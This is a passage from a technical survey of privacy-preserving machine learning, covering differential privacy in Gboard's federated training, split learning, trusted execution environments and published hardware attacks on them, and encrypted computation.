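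In this arrangement, users have to trust the server to add the noise. With secure aggregation, each phone can instead add a small share of the noise before masking its update. With 6,500 phones, each share needs a standard deviation of $7.38/\sqrt{6{,}500}$, about 0.09, because the variances of independent noise add. The server sees only the sum, whose noise has the full standard deviation of 7.38. Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) point out in *DP-Forward* that a single share is too small to protect a message the server can read separately, and that the sum loses the noise of any phone that drops out. Daly and colleagues report that Google's earlier system combined secure aggregation with this distributed noise, although Google added the noise centrally for the 2023 models.

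Secure aggregation also works only with whole numbers. Each phone therefore multiplies its clipped update by a large constant, rotates it at random so that no entry is unusually large, and rounds every entry up or down at random. Rounding can make the update slightly longer than the clipping limit, so the privacy calculation uses a slightly higher limit, and the phone rounds again if the update exceeds it.

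### Noise that partly cancels between rounds

Standard differentially private training relies on random sampling for much of its privacy guarantee, because an observer doesn't know which records a given step used. Google can't sample phones uniformly, since they take part only when charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It therefore uses DP-FTRL (differentially private follow the regularized leader), which gives a strong guarantee without random sampling.

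In the simplest version, the model after any round is the starting weights plus the sum of all the average updates so far. If the server added fresh noise in every round, this sum would contain seven noise terms after seven rounds. DP-FTRL instead adds one noise term to each block of one, two, four, eight or more rounds. The sum after seven rounds combines the blocks for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so it contains only three noise terms. After round 8, a single block covers all the rounds, so the sum contains only one.

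Over 1,024 rounds, each update now belongs to 11 blocks, so the noise added to each block must be $\sqrt{11}$ times as large to give a phone that takes part once the same protection. The total after 1,023 rounds combines ten blocks, so its noise is $\sqrt{11 \times 10}$, or about 10.5, times what a single block would need if each update belonged to only one. With fresh noise in every round, it would be $\sqrt{1{,}023}$, or about 32, times that amount. Newer versions, including the one Daly and colleagues use, replace the tree of blocks with a mixing pattern that the server can adapt to the training schedule.

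A phone that takes part more often needs more noise to hide its contributions. Google therefore uses a timer to keep each phone out of training for a period after it contributes. For Spanish in Spain, a 24-hour timer kept a phone's contributions at least 313 rounds apart, and a 144-hour timer raised this to 526. The number of phones also limits this gap. With cohorts of 6,500, it can't exceed about 647 rounds for about 4.2 million phones, or about 153 for a million. Xu and colleagues therefore consider a strong guarantee difficult with a million phones if training takes 3,000 rounds.

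### The Gboard record

Google reports its privacy budgets in zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which measures the loss with a single number, $\rho$. For one release with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change that one contributor can make to the result. The values for successive releases add up. A general formula converts $\rho$ to the more familiar $\varepsilon$ for any chosen $\delta$:

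$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Google released its first keyboard model with a formal guarantee in February 2022, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). It predicted the next word in Spanish and had a $\rho$ of 0.81, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.4 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. By the following year, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty such models. They compared each new model with the one it replaced, in live tests on users' phones:

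| Next-word model | Phones, millions | Most rounds per phone | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ by the formula | Change in accuracy | Replaced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | 3.2 | 4 | 0.48 | 7.1 | +12.49% | Word-sequence counts |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 | 8 | 1.86 | 14.9 | +7.82% | Word-sequence counts |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.0 | +0.48% | Private neural network, $\rho$ = 0.81 |
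| English, US | 13 | 7 | 1.31 | 12.3 | +0.11% | Neural network without privacy |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 15 | 2 | 0.25 | 5.0 | +0.15% | Neural network without privacy |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.9 | +0.29% | Neural network without privacy |

The private models did about as well as the neural networks trained without privacy, though the rate at which US users picked a suggested word fell by 0.30% to 0.39%. Some drawbacks of private training may be hidden, because the private models had first trained on public web pages. In one test, this saved about 1,000 rounds of private training.

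Google gained privacy mainly by using more phones per round. Xu and colleagues compared cohorts of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with cohorts of 6,500 and a multiplier of 7. With a clipping limit of 1, the noise on the average is about 0.0011 per entry in both cases, and accuracy was similar or slightly better with the larger cohort. But the noise on the sum is 13 times as large with the larger cohort, which hides each phone far better. Each round also takes 13 times as much work, and secure aggregation was noticeably slower with cohorts of this size.

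The guarantees are still modest. A more exact calculation than the formula gives $\varepsilon$ values of 4.49 to 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Under the definition, one phone's data could make an outcome up to 89 times as likely at the lower end of that range, and about 880,000 times as likely at the upper end. These are worst-case limits, so real attackers may learn much less. The guarantees cover everything on a device and every version of the model, but not the privacy lost when engineers use the same data to tune settings.

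### Larger cohorts, smaller groups and bigger models

Daly and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the cohort size and number of rounds for a fixed privacy budget. If the total number of contributions (cohort size times rounds) stays the same, a larger cohort improves the signal-to-noise ratio. But the ratio drops suddenly whenever the total becomes large enough that some phones must take part one more time. With 10 million phones and cohorts of 6,500, for example, 4,615 rounds use each phone at most three times if the schedule is perfectly even. One more round requires some phones to contribute a fourth time, which means adding more noise throughout the run. Beyond a certain size, larger cohorts also add little to what the model learns per round.

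Better scheduling alone can greatly reduce the noise needed. For an English model with cohorts of 6,500, Daly and colleagues needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to reach a $\rho$ of 0.232 after 5,000 rounds when a phone could take part up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. Google's newer system, which stores the phones' encrypted data before training begins, used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, and needed a multiplier of only 5.16.

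A small group of institutions can't reduce the noise this much by averaging. With 20 hospitals, a noise multiplier of 7.38 leaves noise of 0.37 on each entry of the average update, about 325 times as much as with 6,500 phones. Hospitals can choose to protect individual patients instead of whole institutions. Each hospital then clips every patient's weight gradient and adds noise once to the sum, which may cover thousands of patients. This doesn't protect facts about the hospital's patients as a group.

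Protecting individual records also takes more computing. Du and colleagues found that privately training BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, took more than three times as much time and memory as their own method, which adds noise to the activations. Private training can also greatly reduce accuracy. In a study they cite, private fine-tuning averaged 65.7% accuracy on four language tasks, compared with 91.8% without privacy.

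Model size matters for both phones and hospitals, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The Gboard models in Xu and colleagues' tests had 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. With a billion parameters, the noise in the example with 6,500 phones would have a length of 36 instead of 3.6. The keyboard results therefore don't show that a large language model could be trained privately with the same trade-offs.

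### Where to add noise in split learning

A split-learning system sends several kinds of message, and noise on one of them does not protect the others:

| What gets noise | What the noise protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The input record | Labels, if the client sends them |
| Cut-layer gradients | Labels, and private features that enter after the cut | Inputs, through the activations |
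| Labels | Labels | Inputs, through the activations |
| Weight gradients of the client's layers | Training records, from people who receive those layers | Activations sent to the server |

Adding noise to the weight gradients would make it safer for hospitals to pass their layers to each other, but it gives no guarantee against the server, though clients may think it does, because the server still receives exact activations. Vepakomma and Ponkshe make the same point about private training in general, which protects the released weights but gives no guarantee for activations.

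Adding noise to the activations protects the inputs, but it greatly reduced accuracy in early experiments. In *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models for Privacy Preserving*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to sort heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five types. The network was 98.9% accurate with or without the split, but some of the activations looked almost exactly like the original heartbeat traces. The researchers then added noise from a Laplace distribution, a standard choice for differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the activations no longer resembled the traces, but accuracy fell to 50%. Giving the client up to eight convolutional layers instead of two also reduced accuracy, and the most revealing activations still resembled the input.

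A later experiment with handwritten digits had a similar result. Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, had five clients take turns training a small classifier. When all five added noise at $\varepsilon = 2$, accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 73%. When only one client added noise, its accuracy was even lower, at 66.3%, while the others kept 98.8%. The server had learned mostly from clean activations and lost its ability to handle noisy ones. Patients or hospitals with the greatest need for privacy would therefore get the least accurate model. The researchers propose also training the server on artificially noisy copies of the clean activations.

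They also compared places to add the noise. At the same $\varepsilon$, noise on the raw input hid more but reduced accuracy much more, and noise at the cut layer gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. They suggest sending fewer activations as well, which reduces leakage and traffic.

The formula for $\rho$ shows why the price is so high. Two activation vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so $\Delta = 2$. Giving one vector the $\rho$ of 0.81 that Google's first private model had for its whole training run requires

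$$\sigma = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.81}} \approx 1.57,$$

and over 768 numbers that noise is about 44 long. If the client sends new activations on ten passes, each pass can use only a tenth of the budget, and the noise grows to 138. A client with frozen layers avoids this extra cost because it has to upload its activations only once.

Qiu and colleagues added noise of only 0.01 times the clipping limit to cut-layer gradients. If this noise has to protect a single record's gradient, $\rho$ is $2^2/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or 20,000, which means almost no formal protection.

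### Guarantees for the labels alone

Hiding a yes-or-no label takes much less noise than hiding a whole record. *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) studies how a company can hide its customers' labels from a partner that holds their features. Without noise, an attacker that knows the company's layers can infer a label almost perfectly. It computes the cut-layer gradient for each of the two possible labels and picks the label whose gradient is closer to the one it received.

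Only noise along the line between the two possible gradients can confuse this attacker. Yang and colleagues therefore add none in any other direction. If the true label is $y$, the company sends

$$\tilde g = g_y + u\,(g_{1-y} - g_y),$$

where $g_y$ is the true cut-layer gradient, $g_{1-y}$ is the gradient for the other label, and $u$ is random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. In the two-pixel network, the prediction was 2 and the label was 1, which gave the cut-layer gradient (1, 2). A label of 0 would have given (2, 4). If $u$ is 0.2, the company sends (1.2, 2.4) and the attacker guesses correctly. If $u$ is 0.7, it sends (1.7, 3.4) and the attacker guesses wrong.

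The attacker is wrong whenever $u$ is more than one half, so its chance of being right is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon/2}$. Yang and colleagues tested the method on two large collections of online advertising data, Avazu and Criteo, in which the model predicts whether someone will click. The prediction scores use a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| $\varepsilon$ | Chance of guessing a label | Prediction score, Avazu | Prediction score, Criteo |
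|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.669 | 0.710 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.742 | 0.764 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.752 | 0.778 |

Without noise, the Avazu score was 0.752, so the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered it by 1.4%. The attack's measured success at that setting was also about 0.70 on both datasets. Two simpler attacks scored only about 0.57 on Avazu, so testing with only those would have overstated the protection.

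The privacy budget doesn't grow with the number of training steps if the company uses each customer once. If a customer appears again, the company can reuse the same $u$, so the attacker can't average two draws of the noise. The company also has to add noise to the updates of its own layers, because later gradients depend on them.

A simpler option is to flip each label at random with probability $p$ before training, which gives $\varepsilon = \ln((1-p)/p)$. Qiu and colleagues used flipping rates of 10% and 1%, which give $\varepsilon$ values of 2.2 and 4.6. In Yang and colleagues' tests, random flipping reduced accuracy more than the Laplace method did when $\varepsilon$ was 1 or less, probably because flipping pushes the gradients in the wrong direction on average. Neither method protects the customers' features, which the other company sends as exact activations.

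### Formal protection for the inputs

A formal privacy guarantee for split learning was still an open problem in 2019. In 2022, Yang and colleagues provided one for labels but left input features as an open question. Du and colleagues partly addressed that question in 2023 with DP-Forward, which protects text that a client passes through the first layers of a language model.

The client runs its text through those layers and gets a table of numbers with one row per token. It scales the whole table to a fixed length, which limits how far apart the tables for any two texts can be, and adds Gaussian noise before sending it. The resulting guarantee is local, and it also covers texts the client sends for prediction after training, which noise on weight gradients can't protect. The labels need separate protection, so Du and colleagues flip them at random.

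In tests on three language tasks with BERT, adding the noise in deeper layers brought accuracy close to that of ordinary training and up to 7.7 percentage points above that of private weight gradients at a similar central $\varepsilon$. The noise reduced the success of attacks that reconstruct text from its embeddings by up to 88 points. It reduced the success of attacks that infer a sensitive attribute, such as the author, by about 41 points on average, compared with 15 for private weight gradients.

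However, to compare accuracy under a local guarantee with accuracy under a central one, Du and colleagues assume that someone shuffles the messages from many users, so that the observer can't tell who sent which. Shuffling gives a smaller central $\varepsilon$ for the same noise. If the server receives each message directly from its sender, only the weaker local guarantee applies.

The method also preserves accuracy best when noise is added in the deeper layers, but the client then has to run most of the model, which makes split learning less attractive. For the first few layers, which a phone could run, Du and colleagues improved accuracy by protecting single tokens instead of whole texts. That guarantee hides whether a patient's note contained one particular word, but the rest of the note may still reveal the diagnosis.

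Formal protection of input features is therefore possible, but strong protection for a whole record, with a small client and little loss of accuracy, is still an open problem. Carlini and colleagues' proof that private encodings can't be useful does not rule this out, because it uses two datasets with opposite labels on every record, and differential privacy only has to hide a change to one record.

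### The Power Mechanism

In October 2025, Vepakomma and Ponkshe proposed the Power Mechanism, a different approach for uploaded representations that uses an encoder with a penalty for privacy loss. They describe it as the first framework for sharing activations with formal differential privacy, although DP-Forward had appeared two years earlier.

The method starts from the density $f(x)$, which is high for common kinds of record $x$ and low for rare ones. The encoder consists of invertible layers that stretch or squeeze the space of records. Where a layer stretches the space, the density of the encoded records falls. If $J_k$ is layer $k$'s table of slopes, the encoder has to satisfy

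$$\left\lVert \nabla_x \log f(x) - \sum_k \nabla_x \log \lvert \det J_k \rvert \right\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

These gradients are taken with respect to the input record, not the model's weights or the cut layer. The condition requires the density of the encoded records to change only slowly as the original record changes. The client trains the encoder with the left-hand side of the condition as a penalty, alongside the loss of a small classifier that keeps the encodings useful. The client then estimates the density from its data, adds a margin for error, and uploads only the encoded records that meet the chosen $\varepsilon$. It also uploads their labels, without protection.

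The researchers compared three kinds of server model with a neural network that the client trained privately on its own:

| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Neural network on encodings | Random forest on encodings | XGBoost on encodings | Private training on the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types, 1.0 | 66.8% | 73.8% | 85.7% | 65.4% |
| Particle collisions, 1.2 | 81.8% | 79.6% | 79.3% | 71.3% |
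| Income, 1.0 | 81.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% | 76.1% |
| Income, 3.0 | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 82.4% |

To reach 65% on the forest data at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the client also used only about a hundredth of the computing that private training required. But the comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because the private network at $\varepsilon = 1$ did no better on the income data than answering "low income" for everyone. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn less than the threshold.

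More seriously, the condition doesn't provide differential privacy as usually defined. The encoder adds no noise, so a record always produces the same encoding. Suppose a column of data holds numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the encoder leaves them unchanged. Both terms in the condition are zero everywhere inside that range, so the encoder satisfies it with $\varepsilon = 0$, the strongest possible value, even though the client publishes its raw data. The condition limits how the density varies across the population, whereas differential privacy limits how well an observer can tell two possible inputs apart. An invertible encoder without noise can't limit that, because anyone who has the encoder can reverse it.

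The encodings may still be hard to reverse for someone without the encoder. Vepakomma and Ponkshe ran a reconstruction attack that recovered the categorical features of 0.36% of records from protected encodings and 3.63% from unprotected ones, so the attack was a weak test of the protection.

To get a formal guarantee for a single upload, a client can add noise to each representation, as in DP-Forward, or to totals that it uploads instead of individual records. Turazza and colleagues' method already needs only summary statistics for each class. With 50 images in a class and each representation clipped to length 1, a noise multiplier of 7.38 adds noise of length about 4 to the class average, compared with 205 for a single representation. The method also uses sums of products, which would need their own noise.

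### Why equal epsilons can mean different protection

The $\varepsilon$ values in these studies cover different data and different messages:

| Work | $\varepsilon$ | Data that may change | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 4.49 to 13.69 | Everything on one device | Every version of the shared model |
| Qiu and colleagues, with label flipping | 2.2 or 4.6 | One label | Gradients computed from flipped labels |
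| Yang and colleagues | 0.1 to 10 | One label | All cut-layer gradients |
| Pham and colleagues | 2 | One input record | Noisy activations |
| Vepakomma and Ponkshe | 0.35 to 3 | Records a distance of 1 apart | One encoding per record |

Google's best keyboard model and label flipping at a rate of 1% have almost the same $\varepsilon$, about 4.5. Label flipping at that rate leaves 99% of the labels correct, so an observer who recovers a customer's training label is almost always right about whether the customer bought something. The keyboard guarantee covers everything a person typed on the phone, and the observer sees only models trained on thousands of phones at a time.

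Vepakomma and Ponkshe's definition multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the distance between two records, so the privacy guarantee also depends on the unit of distance. Even if the encoder met that definition, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would become 10 for two patients whose records were 10 apart. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres, for example, can therefore change the guarantee for the same $\varepsilon$.

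Studies also differ in how they compare two datasets. Google's guarantee compares a phone's update with an update of zeros, so a clipped update can change the sum by at most 1. A local guarantee compares any two messages, which can be 2 apart, so $\rho$ is four times as large for the same noise. The reported $\varepsilon$ also depends on the choice of $\delta$. Google's first private model has an $\varepsilon$ of 9.4 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ but 6.9 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

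A guarantee that covers more of a person's data can look weaker than it is when compared by $\rho$ alone. Xu and colleagues note that all their models have a smaller $\rho$ than the US Census Bureau's, which is above 2.6. A census response contains a few answers about a person, while a phone may hold months of private messages, so the gap in protection is larger than the difference in $\rho$ indicates.

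## Protecting the message or protecting the machine that reads it

Federated learning, split learning and representation sharing all limit what a client sends, but the message still reveals too much, so they also need noise or cryptography. Another view is that what leaves the device matters less than who can read it and for what purpose. If a client could be sure that only a privacy-preserving program would read its records, it could send the records themselves. Google introduced federated learning to keep training data on phones, but it now trains some of its keyboard models on data that phones upload in encrypted form.

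### A definition that no longer says where the data stays

Under the 2019 definition in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, each client keeps its raw data and sends only focused updates. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, dropped that condition. Their definition asks instead that clients keep full control over their data, over the set of programs that may use it, and over how those programs anonymise their results. It rests on four principles:

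- Users can see and control what happens to their data.
- Every party, including the server, gets as little information as possible.
- Released results have a formal guarantee, such as differential privacy.
- Users or outside auditors can verify these claims.

Basic federated averaging does not meet this definition, because a client cannot control what the server does with its model update. A system that collects raw data can meet it with the right safeguards.

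Google also had practical reasons for the change. Its phone-based system could train models of only about 10 to 20 million parameters, and phones had to be online at the right moment to take part. Nobody outside the company could check that the server added the promised noise. Daly and colleagues argued in 2024 that the service provider never sees a single device's information under either definition, and that encryption and protected hardware now enforce this, where previously the location of the computation did. This overstates the protection in the older systems because, as they acknowledge, a dishonest server in the first generation could read individual updates and infer private details from them.

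### One upload and a published list of programs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) has to hide data from the machine's operator and prove which program is running. Google uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor, the operator's software for managing virtual machines, can't read it. The processor proves which program is running through remote attestation, in which it takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for.

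The system that Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026 works as follows.

1. Engineers write a training program and place its full text in an access policy, along with fingerprints of the software that may run it. They publish the policy in a public log.
2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs. The phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software.
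3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it once.
4. When training starts, the key service checks the attestation of any machine that asks for decryption keys. It releases them only to the programs in the policy.
5. A main TEE runs the training program and shares the work among other TEEs. They compute the model updates that the phones used to compute, and add noise with a newer version of DP-FTRL.
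6. Only the noisy models leave the TEEs.

Noise would give little protection if the operator could repeat a round many times. If the true total is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the average of 100 runs with fresh noise would be off by only about 0.4. The key service therefore keeps a record of what each program has already released. If a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it can resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it would then release old results again with new noise.

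The operator can't erase this record by restarting the key service, because the record and the decryption keys share the same memory, and a restart that clears the record also destroys the keys. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains this for an earlier Google system that uses the same service for statistics instead of training.

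Deletion is harder to guarantee. The keys expire after a set time, 30 days in one example, but the key service has no trusted clock and relies on the operator's. Cheu and colleagues point out that an operator whose clock is wrong would stop receiving uploads, because phones reject keys that appear expired or not yet valid. This deters the operator less once it has collected all the data it wants.

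### What changed for the keyboard models

Daly and colleagues compared how many phones each system reached with a Japanese model, and compared privacy in a live test with an English one:

| | Phones compute updates | Phones upload encrypted data |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model, phones that contributed | 8.5 million of 35.5 million available (23.9%) | 17.8 million |
| Japanese model, time to reach them | 38 days of training | About 6 days of collection before training |
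| English model, $\rho$ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model, $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| English model, training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the older system, 20.5 million available phones never received any work, and another 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones that were often plugged in had more chances to take part, so their owners had more influence on the model. A phone in the new system only has to prepare one upload, which interruptions rarely prevent.

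The wider reach also reduces the noise needed, because each phone contributes less often. Training for 3,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500 takes 19.5 million contributions, an average of 2.3 per phone with 8.5 million phones but 1.1 with 17.8 million. The better scheduling described in the previous section reduces the noise further, which requires having all the uploads in advance.

Each arm of the live test included 3.5 million phones. Typing speed and the share of words users changed stayed about the same. The gain looks smaller when the budgets are converted to $\varepsilon$ with the formula from the previous section, because $\rho$ fell by two thirds but $\varepsilon$ by less than half. In the worst case the definition allows, one phone's data could make an outcome about 4,100 times as likely under the old budget and about 106 times as likely under the new one. The old figure is already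 adjusted to the newer noise method, so the better method does not explain the difference.

Google had trained keyboard models with smaller privacy budgets before. By 2024 it had launched more than thirty with formal guarantees, the lowest $\rho$ being 0.0144. The larger advance is that outsiders can now check the budget in the published program. Under secure aggregation, a phone owner's privacy also depended on the other participants being real. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) designed the new system so that a phone can verify before uploading that the program will add enough noise to protect its owner even if every other participant is fake.

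Proving the same thing by cryptography alone would be far slower. Zero-knowledge proofs show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its inputs. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that these proofs can make private training over 1,000 times slower, even for a model with 10 million parameters, the size of the largest model Google has trained on its new system so far.

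The system has therefore not yet produced the much larger models that were one of the reasons for building it. Daly and colleagues used as few as 14 machines and expect larger models may need graphics processors (GPUs) inside the TEEs. Ge and colleagues found that private training entirely inside an ordinary processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on a GPU for language models, and about 20 times as long for an image classifier. Only the newest GPUs, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support TEEs, and older ones have a slow form of support or none.

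Ge and colleagues reduced the overhead to between 4.4% and 14.9% by running the heavy computation on an unprotected GPU while a TEE adds the noise and checks a random sample of the GPU's work. This suits a hospital that already holds its patients' records and wants to prove that it trained privately. It would not suit Google's purpose, because whoever controls the unprotected GPU can read the training data.

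### When the protection fails

A failure would expose more in the new system than in the old one, where an attacker who defeated secure aggregation would get model updates and still have to extract the text from them. Defeating the TEEs would expose the text itself, possibly from millions of phones at once, because the server stores the uploads together until training ends.

A company can both limit the message and protect the machine. In Meta's Papaya system, phones compute model updates and the server combines them inside TEEs. Eichner and colleagues also describe a version of their own system that begins with updates from phones. If the hardware's protection failed, an attacker would get only the updates. But a phone has to compute each update from the current model, so it must be online during training. Google would lose the flexible scheduling behind its privacy gains, and models would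 still have to fit on a phone.

Google's design also requires trust in companies that phone owners have no dealings with. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, users must trust that AMD built no back door into the chips, keeps its root keys safe and has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware. They must also trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically.

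Eichner and colleagues reply that an attack needs both a flaw in the TEE and a dishonest or compromised operator to exploit it. As long as the chip maker and the operator do not collude, each limits the damage the other can do. This argument is good when the operator would need the chip maker's secret keys, but weaker when the flaw is publicly known, because a dishonest operator can then exploit it alone.

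A phone can check that a policy is in the public log, but not that the program's noise calculation is right. Someone with the necessary skill also has to read the program and report any errors. Eichner and colleagues accept that a careless or malicious policy could leave users with too little protection, and rely on auditors to detect it.

Even a TEE that works as intended reveals information through side channels, the traces that a computation leaves outside the encrypted memory. Cheu and colleagues say that their system does not yet protect against three of them: the lengths of encrypted messages, the timing of operations and the pattern of memory accesses. Memory accesses matter for text because a language model looks up one row of its embedding table for every token, so someone who could see which rows it read could work out the words.

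*TDXRay* (2026) examines which such signals remain visible to the operator of an Intel TDX machine. Its method traces a protected virtual machine's memory accesses down to single cache lines, the small blocks in which a processor fetches data. In a bulletin on this research, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques as known and outside the threats that SEV-SNP is meant to stop. AMD advises developers to write programs whose timing does not depend on secret data, which shifts responsibility from the chip maker to the people who write the training software.

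Operators of Google's system can also see which uploads each training round uses, though not what the uploads contain. Daly and colleagues plan to hide that selection, which would let random sampling strengthen the privacy guarantee.

### Cheap attacks on server hardware

Since 2025, researchers have broken the main server TEEs with an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven (2025) announced that September, uses a $50 board to redirect protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affects DDR4 machines that rely on SEV-SNP or Intel's older SGX. According to KU Leuven, data-centre maintenance staff or a government agency could get the necessary access, and the attack leaves no trace.

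The attack in *TEE.fail* works on machines with the newer DDR5 memory. It relies on server TEEs always encrypting the same data at the same address the same way. An attacker watching the memory can therefore recognise a value when it reappears, even without being able to read it. To sign something, a program repeatedly looks up entries in a table, using a few bits of the secret key to choose each one. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the program fills the table, then learns those bits by watching which entries the program reads.

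In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. With the key, they could sign attestation reports for programs that ran outside any TEE. Their targets included blockchain services but not Google's system. However, Google's key service also releases keys based on attestation reports, so a forged report that passed its checks could let the phones' data reach an unprotected computer.

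In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues attacked the memory without reading it, using a board that makes a memory module discard chosen writes. The protected program then continues to use old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption can't show whether data is current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. An attacker can install the board in minutes but also needs control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), which a dishonest operator already has.

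Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks because they require "a very high degree of sophistication" and have no known remedy. Such attacks no longer require that sophistication, since Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. But they still largely lack a remedy. Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

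The remaining remedies try to establish where a machine is and who looks after it. Chuang and colleagues describe location checks and lists of approved processors, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation hosting a machine endorse it. These measures help a customer who trusts a large cloud provider but not an unknown operator. They do little for a phone owner who wants protection from the company that runs the data centre, because that company would give the endorsement.

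Other attacks need only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can misdirect data inside the processor so that some protections never start, then read and change the memory of virtual machines under SEV-SNP or forge their attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in an AMD processor's cache. Manufacturers can fix flaws like these more easily. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD's first patches for both were dated 12 August, and the company planned further firmware for server makers in November and December.

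Google's access policies can require a minimum firmware version, which keeps uploads away from unpatched AMD machines. This safeguard works only if the attestation report is genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed used to derive the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server chips.

### A key that the server also holds

Encrypting a message protects it only from people who don't have the key. The secret rotation of activations in split learning has the same limit, because the client shares the rotation with the server. If the client in the two-pixel network rotates its activations, (1, 0.5), by 90°, it sends (−0.5, 1). The server rotates them back before it runs its layers, so its memory then holds the same activations an unprotected client would have sent.

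Politis and Pappas call these two protections wire confidentiality and host confidentiality. In one project they reviewed, the original claim was that a shared rotation protected activations from a compromised cloud server without any tradeoff, but the tests had covered only a network eavesdropper, who lacked the key.

Changing the key often does not solve this problem, because the server receives every new key too. It can only limit how much an eavesdropper gains from working out one key, and it can slow the model. With a language model of 12 billion parameters, changing the rotation every 16 tokens reduced the speed from 7.6 to 2.8 tokens per second. In separate tests with a smaller model, one new rotation per session added almost no delay.

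A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps data confidential from the machine's operator by holding the decryption key in memory that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. An operator who can break the TEE can decrypt the data, so the encryption then protects it only in transit to the machine.

### Computing without the key

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't decrypt. The client could encrypt its activations, 1 and 0.5, and keep the key. The server would multiply the encrypted numbers by its weights, 1 and 2, add the products and return the encrypted result, which the client would decrypt to get the prediction, 2. The server would learn neither the activations nor the prediction.

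Kun (2026), an engineer at Google, argues that computing on encrypted data turns the trade-off between privacy and useful features into a question of computing overhead. The privacy guarantee depends only on cryptography, so an interposer on the server's memory would capture nothing useful. Google's HEIR software converts trained models to work on encrypted inputs, and its demonstrations include content recommendations and credit-card fraud detection. Kun says the overhead is still considerable but falling quickly. Part of it comes from steps other than addition and multiplication. To replace negative values with zero, for example, the server has to use an approximation built from many multiplications or send the numbers back to the client at every layer.

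The HEIR demonstrations cover only prediction, so their speed can't be compared with the eight- to ninefold slowdown of training inside a TEE. Khan and Michalas include cryptographic methods among the defences for split learning, but training under encryption is harder than prediction because the server has to adjust its own weights using a gradient that depends on the activations. In the two-pixel network, this gradient is the error, 1, times the activations, which gives (1, 0.5), so decrypting it for the server would reveal the activations.

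The weights could stay encrypted after the first step, but the server would then have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which is slower than multiplying them by known weights. Alternatively, the client could decrypt the gradient for a whole batch, add noise and send the total to the server as an update to the server's layers. Adding noise once could then protect the whole batch, as in federated learning.

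Multi-party computation splits the data between servers instead of encrypting it under one key. Suppose the client writes its activations in tenths, as 10 and 5, and calculates modulo 100, as in the secure aggregation example. It splits 10 into the random shares 64 and 46, and 5 into 81 and 24. One server receives 64 and 81 and computes 1 × 64 + 2 × 81 = 226, which wraps to 26. The other receives 46 and 24 and computes 1 × 46 + 2 × 24 = 94. The results add up to 120, which wraps to 20, or 2.0 in the original units.

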